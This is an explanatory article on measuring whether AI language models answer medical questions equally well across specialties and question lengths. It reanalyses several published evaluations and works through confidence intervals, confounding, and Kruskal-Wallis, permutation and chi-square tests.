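# Whether language models answer health questions equally well across medical specialties and question lengths, and how to test it

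## What it means for a model to do better in one specialty than in another

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text how to write replies to text. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are the best-known products. People ask them health questions about symptoms, diagnosis, treatment or urgency. A patient may ask whether a rash can wait until Monday, while a hospital doctor may ask how far to cut a drug dose for someone with failing kidneys. More than 80% of physicians use AI tools in their practice, according to Spichak, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR.

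Researchers usually report how well a model answers health questions as one number, its average score over all the questions in a test. A model with a good average might still be weak in one specialty, such as neurology, dermatology or obstetrics. It might also do well on one-line questions and badly on a full page of patient history. A dermatology clinic deciding whether to let its staff use a model wants the model's score on dermatology questions. That score is harder to get than the average because it is based on far fewer questions, and someone has to decide which ones count as dermatology.

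### How evaluators score an answer

Multiple-choice testing takes the least effort. The model picks an option, and a program checks the letter against the answer key. The results are easy to compare across models, but Garcia-Gasulla, Bayarri-Planas and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Aloe Family recipe for open and specialized healthcare LLMs* that choosing a letter is a poor measure of how well a model writes advice. They also say developers have used the popular exam sets so often to choose between models that the sets show signs of saturation.

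Physicians can instead rate free-text answers. A team at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, did this in a comparison published in Nature Medicine in 2026. It collected answers from six AI systems to 100 anonymised queries that clinicians had typed into the hospital's own GPT service during their work. Twelve physicians scored the answers from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written each one. Three of them rated each answer, for a total of 1,800 ratings.

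The journal's *Peer Review File*, which contains the referees' objections and the team's replies, reports low agreement between these raters on single answers, from 0.10 to 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But most disagreements were between neighbouring scores, and all twelve physicians ranked the general-purpose models above the specialised clinical tools. Averaging over 100 queries smooths out the disagreement on individual answers, but averaging over a specialty with six queries does so much less.

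A rubric is a list of points that an answer should contain. For a question about chest pain, it might give credit for advising an emergency call and for asking about breathlessness. The score is the share of the available points that the answer earns. OpenAI's HealthBench works this way, as does LiveMedBench, which applies rubrics to patients' posts. Physicians write or approve the points, but a language model usually does the grading, and the choice of grader can affect the scores. The 2025 preprint of the NYU study *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues) used a single OpenAI model to grade the answers, and an OpenAI model ranked first. A referee called this circular. For the published version, the team used a majority vote of three models from different companies, and it now treats the physician ratings as its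 main evidence.

With any of these methods, a researcher can choose a threshold and calculate the failure rate as the share of answers that fall below it. The researcher also has to decide how to count refusals. In the NYU study, one of the clinical tools, UpToDate Expert AI, declined to answer 19% of the clinicians' queries.

### Where the averages stood in 2026

The NYU team tested three general-purpose models, as available in February 2026, and two products for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. It added Google's AI Overview for the clinicians' queries. MedQA, the multiple-choice part, consists of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Dennstädt, in *Medicine*, an article for the German news site heise, reported these results:

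| System | MedQA, % correct (500 questions) | HealthBench, points of 100 (500 prompts) | Physicians' rating, 1–4 (100 queries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 |

Exam questions state all the relevant facts in one paragraph, but patients rarely do. "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," Dominic King of Microsoft AI told Reuters (*Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, 2026). King's team published a harder kind of test in Science in October 2026. *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes how it runs. The system starts with a brief case summary that does not reveal the diagnosis. It then asks questions and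 orders tests, and a second program answers from the full case file, inventing a realistic result where the file has none. When the system commits to a diagnosis, a third program scores it from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct.

Microsoft's system scored 83.2% on difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, while generalist physicians scored 36.1%. On emergency department admissions, the system scored 80.3% and the physicians scored 46.8%, according to the abstract quoted in *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026). These were simulations that did not measure patient outcomes, and the study did not compare the system with specialist teams, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) noted.

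Gemini's 97.4% on MedQA leaves 13 wrong answers out of 500. If those errors are spread evenly across specialties, each specialty has a failure rate near 2.6%. If ten of them fall in one specialty with 30 questions, the failure rate is 33% there and 0.6% across the rest, with the same 97.4% average. When averages are this high, someone choosing between these models for a particular clinic learns much more from where the errors are than from a one-point difference in the average.

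High exam scores may also fail to carry over to other work. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes BRIDGE, a test of 95 models on 87 tasks from real clinical data. Even the strongest commercial models were unreliable on tasks resembling everyday clinical documentation.

### Reading a gap between two specialties

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center and the Technical University of Catalonia published one of the few tables of model accuracy by medical specialty. Their best model, Qwen2.5-Aloe-Beta-72B, answered 92% of allergy questions and 71% of surgery questions correctly. What could this 21-point gap mean?

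If a model scores lower on surgery questions than on allergy questions, the gap could reflect a true difference, meaning that the model would do worse over all the surgery questions one might ask than over all the allergy questions. Statisticians call real differences between groups heterogeneity. The gap could also be sampling noise, because a test contains only some of the possible questions, and those chosen for one specialty may happen to be easier for the model. Or it could come from the kinds of question in each group rather than the specialty itself. All three explanations can be partly right.

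Noise is the easiest of them to put a number on. Suppose a model answers 7 of 10 neurology questions correctly. The observed proportion p is 0.7 and the number of questions n is 10. The standard error says how far such a proportion typically strays from the true rate when someone draws a fresh set of questions:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.7 × 0.3/10) ≈ 0.145

The standard error is about 14 percentage points. A common shortcut for getting a 95% interval is to add and subtract 1.96 standard errors from the score, which here gives 42% to 98%. This shortcut is unreliable for small groups and high scores. With 10 correct out of 10, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty.

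The Wilson interval avoids this. It goes through the possible true rates and keeps each one that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed result, working out the standard error from the candidate rate and not from the observed one. In a formula, with z = 1.96, its two ends are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 7 correct answers out of 10, the 95% interval is about 40% to 89%, so the score could come from a model that is wrong more often than right or from one that is right almost nine times in ten. For 10 out of 10, the interval is 72% to 100%. It narrows slowly as questions are added, to 60% to 78% for 70 out of 100 and 67% to 73% for 700 out of 1,000. The "95%" means that if researchers drew many sets of questions and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

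The Aloe table doesn't give confidence intervals or the number of questions per specialty, so readers cannot tell how precise the 92% score for allergy is. The Wilson interval would be 75% to 98% if the score came from 25 questions, and 88% to 95% if it came from 250.

Researchers comparing two groups usually start from a null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no true difference. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if that assumption holds. For example, a model might get 7 of 10 questions right in neurology and 9 of 10 in cardiology. If someone wrote the twenty results on cards, four of them marked wrong, then shuffled the cards and dealt two piles of ten, the wrong cards would split three to one or four to none in 58% of all possible deals. The p-value is therefore 0.58, which means chance alone would often produce a gap of 20 points or more.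 With 70 of 100 against 90 of 100, the gap is the same size, but the p-value falls below 0.001.

Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. A large p-value may only mean that there were too few questions to detect a difference, so it does not show that two groups are equal. The p-value is also not the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

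Even 500 questions can be too few to distinguish two models. In their preprint, Vishwanath and colleagues reported that GPT-5 scored 96.2% on MedQA (95% interval 94.1% to 97.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro scored 94.6% (92.3% to 96.3%). The difference is eight questions, and the p-value was 0.51 after correction for multiple comparisons. That test had the advantage that both models answered the same questions, so the team could look at those that only one model got right. A comparison between two specialties cannot pair results in this way because they have no questions in common.

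Splitting a test into many groups makes it more likely that at least one will look weak by chance. If the 500 questions on which Gemini made 13 errors were divided evenly among 17 specialties, about 29 in each, and there were no true differences between specialties, chance alone would leave seven or eight specialties with no errors. Slightly more than half the time, at least one specialty would have three or more errors, a failure rate of 10% or higher. The NYU preprint broke its MedQA results down by organ system and type of competency. A referee objected that the subgroup analyses had wide confidence intervals, and the team replied that it had removed all grouped analysis and kept only comparisons between individual models.

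Specialties can differ in score because their tests contain different types of question, and adding more questions with the same mix won't fix this. For example, a model might get 95% of factual-recall questions right and 75% of questions about what to do next, in every specialty. If four-fifths of the allergy questions are recall and four-fifths of the surgery questions are about what to do next, the model scores 91% in allergy and 79% in surgery. Statisticians call this confounding: the effect of specialty is mixed up with the effect of question type. A surgeon whose own queries resemble the test questions would still see the lower accuracy, but the gap doesn't show that the model knows less about surgery.

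All ten models in the Aloe table scored lower on surgery than on allergy. Because they all answered the same questions, this result is equally consistent with a true weakness in surgery and with a harder set of surgery questions. Most of the models also share one of two parent models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among ten unrelated models would be.

### Who decides what counts as neurology, or as long

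A specialty is a label that a person or program attaches to a question. Exam boards label their own questions, physicians label questions for studies, and language models are increasingly used for labeling. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to sort each question into one of a set of categories. They started with 61 labels from medicine, nursing and dentistry, then merged overlapping labels and dropped those with too few questions after sorting, which left 17. There were no correct labels to check the sorting against, so people reviewed random samples.

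Each step affects what a reader can learn from the table. Psychiatry and paediatrics are not among the 17, so the table cannot show a weakness in either. Merging two labels hides any difference between them. Many questions also fit more than one label. For example, a question about a seizure in late pregnancy belongs to both neurology and obstetrics.

Random labelling mistakes usually make specialties look more alike than they are. Suppose two specialties have the same number of questions, and a model's true accuracy is 90% in one and 70% in the other. If the sorter mislabels a random fifth of each specialty's questions as belonging to the other, the observed figures become 86% and 74%, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12. Mistakes that are not random can make specialties look more different than they are. For example, if the sorter labels every confusing question as surgery, surgery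 will look harder than it is.

Length also needs a definition, because a researcher can count characters, words or tokens, the pieces of text a language model processes. A common English word is often a single token, while a drug name may take several. "Is ibuprofen safe with lisinopril?" has five words and 34 characters, but its token count depends on the model. The same question can also have different word counts in different languages, and a pasted table of blood results can add many tokens but hardly any words. In a test like Microsoft's, the text grows with every question the system asks, so the system partly determines the length of the case. Two studies that both divide their questions into "short" and "long" may therefore use quite different cutoffs.

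## 212 everyday health questions at Penn State

In November 2024, Pennsylvania State University held the Diagnose-a-thon, a week-long competition in AI health advice. Participants asked a chatbot about real or invented health problems and submitted its answers, and nine of the university's physicians rated them. Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) compared the ratings between specialties and between short and long questions in *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?*. They had 212 answers from 34 people, a reasonable number for estimating an overall average, but most specialties had very few answers.

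The team wanted everyday questions from general users, which sets of exam questions don't contain. Most of the 34 participants were students. Twenty-two came from departments related to computer science and four from medical ones, so their questions may differ from those of older or sicker people.

### How the physicians rated the answers

Participants could act as a patient, act as a medical professional with a hypothetical case, or try something more unusual in an "out-of-the-box" track. They also chose which of four models to use, and two-thirds of the answers came from Gemini 1.5 Pro. The companies have since replaced all four models with much stronger ones, so the scores are a poor guide to how a chatbot would answer today.

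The organisers divided the answers equally among the nine physicians, about 24 each. Only one physician rated each answer, from 0 (very low) to 5 (very high) on validity, quality of information, understanding and reasoning, and harm. Validity covers whether the answer is correct, relevant, current and complete. The team counted an answer as valid if it scored 3 or more for validity, and as not harmful if it scored 2 or less for harm.

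| Model | Answers | Valid | Not harmful | Mean validity (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 | 84.6% | 80.8% | 4.27 |
| GPT-3.5 | 40 | 82.5% | 62.5% | 3.40 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 140 | 73.6% | 67.1% | 3.20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6 | 50.0% | 66.7% | 2.67 |
| All | 212 | 76.2% | 67.3% | – |

The failure rates are therefore 23.8% for validity and 32.7% for harm. These rates depend heavily on the passing threshold. A rating of 3 means "average" on the physicians' form, and only 56% of the answers would have passed if the team had required a 4.

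The published counts are slightly inconsistent. The team gives a total of 212, but the three tracks add up to 214, and the overall percentages correspond to whole numbers of answers only if the total is 214. An early announcement, *Competition highlights generative AI's power, pitfalls for medical diagnoses*, published by Penn State, gave a total of 200 and a breakdown by track that adds up to 220. It also put the share of accurate answers above 85%, based on the participants' own checks as well as the panel's. A difference of two answers hardly changes an average over 212, but it is a fifth of the answers in a specialty that has ten.

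### Which specialties looked weak

Most specialties had a median validity rating of 4. Obstetrics and gynaecology had the highest median, while internal medicine, neurology and dermatology had medians of 3. For harm, where a higher rating is worse, most specialties had a median of 1, but internal medicine had 2 and neurology had 3.

Mingole and colleagues offered a separate explanation for each weak specialty. Internal medicine physicians dominated the panel and may have judged answers in their own field more strictly. The neurology questions were largely about rare conditions that are hard to diagnose and often dangerous. Dermatologists rely on looking at and touching the skin, which a text description cannot replace. They also noted that Ríos-Hoyo and colleagues had reported low accuracy in the same three specialties in 2024.

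If these explanations are right, the medians are a weaker measure of the models' medical knowledge than they seem. The first explanation is about the raters, and the second is about which neurology questions the participants happened to ask. Only the dermatology explanation would apply to most questions in its specialty, and that difficulty would shrink if users could attach a good photograph and the model could read it.

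The list of weak specialties also varies with who describes the results and which rating they use. Psychiatry was not among the three with the lowest validity, but it had low medians for quality of information and for understanding and reasoning. In the Miami Herald interview *Doctor GPT?* (2026), Amulya Yadav, one of the study's authors, named dermatology, mental health and cases that need tests as the weak areas. He said the models did very well on general medical concerns such as colds and flu, although internal medicine, which includes many such concerns, was one of the three weak specialties in the ratings. He also mentioned the "limited sample size". Penn State's June 2026 news release, *Calling Doctor GPT*, added otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat medicine) to the strong specialties.

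### What ten answers can show

The team left out specialties with fewer than ten answers to make the comparison more reliable. A minimum like this removes the most extreme flukes, such as a specialty that scores 0% on two questions, but the remaining scores can still be imprecise. For example, a specialty with 8 valid answers out of 10 has a 95% Wilson interval of 49% to 94%.

Exam results vary in a similar way. *Performance of AI tools across specialties*, a table that collects older studies, lists four scores for ChatGPT-3.5 in cardiology: 33.3% on 12 questions, 58.5% on 41, 44.7% on 208, and 57.8% on an unstated number. The question sets differed, which may explain part of the spread. But the 95% confidence interval for 4 correct answers out of 12 runs from 14% to 61%, which includes the other three scores.

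The problem grows when someone looks at many small groups and picks out the best and the worst. Suppose there are ten specialties with ten answers each, and the true rate of valid answers is 76% in every one. The number of valid answers in each specialty then follows a binomial distribution, and each specialty's score has a standard error of 13.5 percentage points. A single specialty will usually score within one or two standard errors of 76%, but the best of the ten scores 94% on average and the worst scores 54%. The expected gap is 40 points even though the specialties do not differ. In half of all such tests, at least one specialty scores 50% or lower.

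This expected range shrinks only with the square root of the number of answers per specialty, from about 19 points with 50 answers to about 13 with 100. A reader who sees a 20-point gap between the best and worst of ten specialties should therefore check how many answers each one had before looking for a cause.

Medians have the same problem, and on a scale with only six values, changing one rating can also move the median by a full point. If a specialty has eleven answers, six rated 4 and five rated 3, the median is 4. If one physician had given a 3 instead of a 4, the median would be 3, but the mean would have fallen by less than a tenth of a point.

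The overall ratings can be used to estimate how often a specialty would look weak by chance alone. The physicians gave 44% of all answers a validity rating of 3 or lower. Ten answers drawn at random from that pool would have a median of 3 or lower about a quarter of the time. Among ten specialties of that size, two or three would therefore look weak by chance, and Mingole and colleagues found three. Even with twenty answers per specialty, the median would be that low more than a fifth of the time.

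Chance is a somewhat less likely explanation for neurology's harm rating. About a third of all answers scored 3 or more for harm, and ten random answers would have a median that high about 7% of the time. But nobody had singled out neurology in advance, and with ten specialties, the probability that at least one would reach a harm median of 3 is about 50%. If neurology had many more than ten answers, chance would be a less likely explanation. Neurology's low validity rating adds little independent evidence against chance, because the same physician rated each answer for both validity and harm, and incorrect answers are often harmful.

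These calculations do not show that the models were equally good in every specialty. A true gap of 15 or 20 points between specialties could easily exist and still produce medians much like these.

### Whether there is a best length for a question

The team sorted the questions by length in characters into seven bins: 50–60, 60–75, 75–100, 100–250, 250–500, 500–1,000 and 1,000–4,000. It chose the boundaries so that each bin had at least 15 questions. Median validity was 2 in the shortest bin, 4 in the three bins from 60 to 250 characters, and 3 in the three longer bins. Mingole and colleagues concluded that there seems to be an ideal length. In their view, a very short question gives the model too little information, while a very long one may contain contradictions or obscure the main point.

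The question "I have had a headache for three days. Should I worry?" has 53 characters and falls in the lowest-rated bin. Adding "It is worse when I lie down." brings it to 82 characters and moves it to one of the highest-rated bins. That detail matters medically because a headache that gets worse when lying down can be a sign of raised pressure in the skull. An equally long sentence about the weather would move the question to the same bin without helping anyone answer it.

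This step, called binning, replaces a continuous measurement, such as length, with a few categories. It makes a chart easy to read, but the result can depend on where the boundaries go. For example, suppose five questions have 52, 55, 58, 62 and 64 characters, and validity ratings of 2, 4, 2, 4 and 4. If the shortest bin ends at 60 characters, it holds the first three questions and has a median rating of 2. Moving the boundary to 65 puts all five questions in that bin and raises the median to 4. A researcher who tries several sets of boundaries and keeps the one with the clearest pattern can therefore seem to find a best question length when there isn't one.

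Even with fixed boundaries, one bin must have the highest average rating. If length made no difference and the seven bins were equally large, that bin would be one of the five middle ones five times out of seven, so chance alone would most often produce the pattern "medium length works best." Treating length as a continuous number in a statistical model avoids the need for boundaries.

The low rating for the shortest questions is stronger evidence than the dip for the long ones. Fifteen answers drawn at random from the whole study would have a median validity of 2 or lower only about 1.3% of the time, and the chance of this happening in at least one of seven bins is about 9%. A median of 3 or lower would occur in about 32% of such draws. The chance that all three long bins would fall that low is about 3%, but the team did not predict that pattern beforehand, and many other patterns would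 have looked just as meaningful.

The ratings for understanding and reasoning also fit the proposed ideal length poorly. The shortest bin again had a median of 2, but the 100–250 bin, which lies within the proposed ideal range, had a median of 3 and did worse than the 250–500 bin.

The team also interviewed seven medical professionals and trainees who had compared answers for a later part of the study. Most of them said that specific questions get better answers, which Mingole and colleagues took as partial support for the length result. But a specific question can also be long. One interviewee's example of a good question was about an intensive care patient on two drugs to raise blood pressure whose blood remained too acidic. The question has about 280 characters before the doctor lists the causes already considered, so it would fall in the team's lower-rated long range.

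### What else could look like a specialty effect

Confounding could explain the gaps between specialties even if they were larger than chance would produce. Participants chose their own model, topic and track, so the design did not keep the specialties comparable.

The mix of models could produce a half-point gap in mean validity between two specialties even if each model were equally good in both. GPT-4o had a mean validity of 4.27 and Gemini 1.5 Pro had 3.20. A specialty with half its answers from each would have an expected mean of 3.7, while one with only Gemini answers would have an expected mean of 3.2. The track could have a similar effect. Answers to people posing as medical professionals had a median harm rating of 3, compared with 1 for those posing as patients. If most of the neurology questions came from the professional track, that alone could explain neurology's harm median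 of 3.

Differences between participants also add variation. Participants sent in about six answers each on average, with no upper limit, so one person may have written most of the questions in a small specialty, using the same model and the same style of prompt. A researcher learns less about a specialty from ten answers sent in by one person than from ten sent in by ten people, because that person's habits affect all of them.

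The prizes gave participants a reason to choose some questions over others. The original announcement, Penn State's *CSRAI Diagnose-a-thon-digital*, promised up to $1,000 for the most verifiable diagnoses, whether accurate or misleading, and a separate $1,000 for the diagnosis that would do the most harm if someone acted on it. The organisers ultimately awarded the main prizes by the physicians' points for validity, quality of information, and understanding and reasoning. Someone hoping for the harm prize had reason to ask about strokes or meningitis, where bad advice can kill, and might have rephrased the question until the model made a serious mistake. Such questions belong mostly to neurology. Participants also chose which answers to submit, so a patient's ordinary experience with the same model could be better or worse than the ratings suggest.

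The physicians may have differed in severity, or how low they tend to rate the same answers. Suppose one physician consistently rates answers a full point lower than another. If the stricter physician rates eight of ten neurology answers and two of ten obstetrics answers, and the other rates the rest, neurology's mean will be 0.6 points lower even if the answers are equally good.

The panel's make-up makes this a serious possibility. According to *Diagnose-a-thon*, the event page of the university's Center for Socially Responsible Artificial Intelligence (CSRAI), seven of the nine physicians worked in internal medicine or one of its branches. The other two were an obstetrician-gynaecologist and a paediatrician, so the panel had no neurologist, dermatologist or psychiatrist. Differences in how harshly the physicians rated would mostly add noise if the organisers assigned answers at random.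 But if they matched answers to the physicians' own fields, the obstetrics ratings might largely reflect one physician's standards.

Mingole and colleagues acknowledged several of these limits: the data set was small, the models had very unequal numbers of answers, and the minimum of ten excluded the less common specialties. They called for a larger and more balanced collection.

### Testing the differences

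The team's 2025 preprint compares the medians in box plots and reports no significance test across specialties or lengths. Neither the 2026 abstract nor the university's release mentions one. The team did use significance tests elsewhere, including when it compared answers written with and without a searchable library of medical textbooks and guidelines. The seven medical professionals chose between the two versions for each model, and they preferred Llama's answers without the library in all six pairs (p = 0.03). The specialty ratings were at least as suitable for a significance test.

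The Kruskal-Wallis test would fit them well. It asks whether ratings in some groups tend to be higher than in others, and it uses only the order of the ratings. That suits a 0–5 scale, where the step from 1 to 2 may not mean the same as the step from 4 to 5. A researcher first puts all the ratings in one list, from lowest to highest, and replaces each with its rank. Equal ratings share the average of their ranks. The researcher then calculates the mean rank in each specialty and combines them into one number:

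H = 12/(N(N + 1)) × Σ nⱼ(R̄ⱼ − (N + 1)/2)²

Here N is the total number of ratings, nⱼ is the number in specialty j, and R̄ⱼ is that specialty's mean rank. If the specialties do not differ, each mean rank should be close to (N + 1)/2 and H should be small.

Suppose three obstetrics answers get validity ratings of 5, 4 and 5, three paediatrics answers get 4, 3 and 5, and three neurology answers get 3, 2 and 4. The medians are 5, 4 and 3. The mean ranks are 7.0, 5.2 and 2.8, and each would be expected to be 5 if ratings did not differ by specialty. The Kruskal-Wallis statistic, H, is 3.5, or 3.8 after the standard correction for ties, which gives a p-value of about 0.15. Nine ratings are too few to rule out chance as the reason the medians differ.

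The tables rely on an approximation that works poorly for groups this small. A permutation test avoids it by keeping the nine ratings fixed and shuffling the specialty labels among them. If specialty makes no difference, every way of assigning the labels is equally likely. Of the 1,680 possible ways, 330 give an H at least as large as the one observed, so the p-value is 330/1,680, or 0.20.

With 212 answers, there are far too many arrangements to list, so a computer would shuffle the specialty labels perhaps 10,000 times and count how often the result is at least as extreme as the real one. The researcher can choose any measure of difference, including the gap between the best and worst specialty. Every shuffled data set also has a best and a worst specialty, so the comparison accounts for picking them after seeing the ratings. To test length, the computer shuffles the ratings among the questions,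 sorts them into length bins and records the gap between the highest and lowest median. If the researcher chose the bin boundaries after looking at the ratings, the computer has to choose them again in the same way for every shuffle, or the p-value will be too small.

A simple shuffle treats all 212 answers as independent and ignores who rated them. To account for some physicians rating more strictly than others, the computer can shuffle specialty labels only among answers rated by the same physician. A strict physician's low ratings then stay with that physician in every shuffle and cannot create a specialty effect. The computer can also shuffle only among answers from the same model, although dividing 212 answers by nine physicians and four models leaves about six per combination. Answers from the same participant need similar care, since shuffling them separately can make the evidence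 look stronger than it is.

Shuffling within each physician's answers only works if each physician rated answers from several specialties. If each had rated only one, the shuffling would change nothing, and no test could tell whether a specialty's low ratings came from worse answers or a stricter physician.

Each answer also received only one rating, which is a problem even when the physicians' specialties overlap. The rating reflects both the quality of the answer and one physician's opinion of it, so when a neurology answer scores 2, a researcher cannot tell whether most physicians would have agreed. This uncertainty may be large, because the NYU physicians agreed little on individual answers.

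It also leaves almost no way to test the team's explanation for internal medicine, that internists are stricter in their own field. A good test would have an internist and a physician from another field rate the same answers. At Penn State, only two physicians came from outside internal medicine. Together they rated about 47 answers, probably few of them in internal medicine, and no internist rated the same ones. Second ratings on a random quarter of the data, 53 answers, would have let the team estimate how much the physicians disagreed, but testing the internists' strictness would also have required more physicians from other fields.

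## 1,426 Medscape cases: is a difference between specialties more than chance?

The Penn State team had too few answers in most specialties for a useful comparison, and its preprint doesn't test whether the differences between them are more than chance. In *Comparative analysis of multimodal large language models GPT-4o and o1 versus clinicians*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 75 to 766 questions in each of five specialty groups. They also published the number of correct answers in each group, so a reader can run that test by hand.

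### The questions and the clinicians' vote

Medscape is a website for health professionals. Its case challenges describe a patient's history, examination and test results, and ask readers to pick an answer from a list. Jung and colleagues collected 1,426 questions, 917 of them with images, from publicly accessible challenges dated May 2011 to June 2024. Nearly all had four or five options, and random guessing would get 23% right. Medscape chooses its cases for teaching and often picks rare or complex conditions, so they are a poor sample of what patients usually have.

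The clinicians' answer to each question was the option that got the most votes on Medscape. Such a vote can do better than a typical voter. If 40% of voters choose the right answer and the other 60% split evenly among three wrong ones, the vote counts as correct even though most voters were wrong. But nobody verified the voters' credentials, and nothing depended on their answers. Jung and colleagues think they may therefore have underestimated how well real clinicians perform.

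OpenAI released the two main models in 2024, GPT-4o in May and o1, which reasons through a problem before answering, in September. Much stronger models have replaced them, so the scores are useful here mainly for working through the statistics. Overall, the clinicians' vote was right on 85.0% of the questions, GPT-4o on 88.4% and o1 on 94.3%.

| Specialty group | Questions | Clinicians' vote | GPT-4o | o1 | Odds ratio, o1 against clinicians (95% interval) | p |
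|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal medicine | 766 | 83.3% | 86.9% | 93.6% | 3.22 (2.24–4.64) | <0.001 |
| Minor specialties | 390 | 85.4% | 91.5% | 95.4% | 4.03 (2.25–7.23) | <0.001 |
| Paediatrics | 108 | 92.6% | 90.7% | 91.7% | 0.88 (0.32–2.39) | 0.798 |
| Major surgery | 87 | 87.4% | 88.5% | 96.6% | 4.62 (1.16–18.46) | 0.030 |
| Psychiatry | 75 | 86.7% | 84.0% | 97.3% | 5.62 (1.19–26.58) | 0.030 |

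The groups are broad. Internal medicine combines ten fields, from allergy to rheumatology. The minor specialties combine eight, including dermatology, neurology and emergency medicine. Major surgery includes obstetrics and gynaecology.

### Testing o1's scores across the five groups

o1 scored 97.3% in psychiatry and 91.7% in paediatrics. Before comparing any two groups, a researcher can ask whether the five scores differ by more than chance would produce. Statisticians call a single test of this kind an omnibus test, and for counts of right and wrong answers the usual one is the chi-square test.

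It starts from the null hypothesis that o1 has the same true accuracy in every group. o1 got 81 of the 1,426 questions wrong, or 5.68%. At that rate, the 108 paediatric questions should have produced 108 × 81/1,426 = 6.13 wrong answers and 101.87 right ones. The actual numbers were 9 and 99. For each of these cells, the researcher squares the difference between the observed count O and the expected count E, and divides by E:

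χ² = Σ (O − E)²/E

In paediatrics, the wrong answers contribute (9 − 6.13)²/6.13 = 1.34 and the right answers (99 − 101.87)²/101.87 = 0.08, for a total of 1.42. The same calculation applies to the other groups.

| Specialty group | Wrong answers | Expected if accuracy is equal | Contribution to χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal medicine | 49 | 43.5 | 0.73 |
| Minor specialties | 18 | 22.2 | 0.83 |
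| Paediatrics | 9 | 6.1 | 1.42 |
| Major surgery | 3 | 4.9 | 0.81 |
| Psychiatry | 2 | 4.3 | 1.27 |
| All | 81 | 81 | 5.06 |

The p-value for a given sum depends on the degrees of freedom, the number of counts that can vary freely. The total number of wrong answers is fixed at 81, so the first four groups' counts determine the fifth, which leaves four degrees of freedom. With four degrees of freedom, chance alone produces a sum of 5.06 or more about 28% of the time, so the p-value is 0.28. A p-value of 0.05 would have required a sum of 9.49. Accuracies from 91.7% to 97.3% are therefore compatible with no true difference between the groups.

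The same calculation gives a p-value of 0.12 for both GPT-4o and the clinicians' vote, although the clinicians' scores range from 83.3% to 92.6%.

The chi-square test relies on an approximation that becomes poor when expected counts are small. A common rule is to accept it if at least 80% of the cells have an expected count of 5 or more and none falls below 1. Two of this table's ten cells have expected counts slightly under 5, so it only just passes. Shuffling the specialty labels, as in the permutation test for the Penn State ratings, would avoid the approximation. Both methods assume that the questions are independent. Jung and colleagues give 1,426 as both the number of cases and the number of questions, but their statistical model allows for several questions about the same case.

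### What a p-value of 0.28 leaves open

The result gives a hospital no good reason to rank the five groups by o1's score, but it doesn't show that o1 is equally accurate in all of them. A 95% interval for the gap between psychiatry and paediatrics, built from the two Wilson intervals, runs from 2 points in favour of paediatrics to 13 points in favour of psychiatry. So o1 could be equally accurate in both, or worse in paediatrics by enough to matter to a children's hospital.

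Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, warned doctors about this mistake using the example of a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins. The trial had 100 patients, although a calculation had shown that it needed 1,800. Its investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, but their 95% interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points. A researcher who wants to claim that two specialties are about equal should decide beforehand how large a gap would matter, say 5 points. The whole interval must then lie within that margin, and the interval for psychiatry and paediatrics would not.

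Jung and colleagues came close to the same mistake when they tested whether the models had seen the cases and their answers during training. If they had, they should do better on older cases. The team compared 1,219 questions from before October 2023, when the models' training data ended, with 207 later ones. The p-values were 0.646 for GPT-4o and 0.249 for o1, and the team inferred that exposure had "minimal to no impact" on accuracy. But with 207 newer questions and an accuracy near 94%, the 95% interval for the gap extends about 3.4 points on either side of the observed value. o1's p-value corresponds to an observed gap of roughly 2 points, so a true gap of 5 points, about half of o1's overall lead over the clinicians, would still be plausible.

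The omnibus test also cannot detect a weak specialty within one of the five groups. Neurology and dermatology were two of the three weak specialties at Penn State, and the Medscape table combines both with six other fields.

Larger groups make smaller gaps detectable. Jung and colleagues also sorted the questions into four types of 190 to 530 questions each. o1 scored 97.0% on questions about the characteristics of a disease and 92.6% on diagnosis. This gap is narrower than the one between psychiatry and paediatrics, but a chi-square test across the four types gives a statistic of 9.3 on three degrees of freedom (p = 0.025). Differences in the mix of question types may therefore explain part of any gap between specialties.

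Tests of newer models often have even fewer cases per specialty. *Diagnostic performance of large language models on the NEJM image challenge* covers 200 image cases in 21 specialties. OpenAI's o4-mini-high, a 2025 model, got 19 of 19 right in paediatrics and 10 of 11 in cardiology. If one wrong answer fell at random among those 30, it would be in cardiology 37% of the time.

### Significant in four groups but not in the fifth

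A hospital might care more about whether o1's lead over clinicians varies between specialties than about whether o1's own accuracy does. According to the study's abstract, o1 significantly outperformed the clinicians' vote in internal medicine, major surgery, psychiatry and the minor specialties. Paediatrics, with a p-value of 0.798, is not on that list. The five p-values would not support the conclusion that o1 has an advantage everywhere except in paediatrics. Jung and colleagues do not claim this, but a reader could easily infer it from the abstract.

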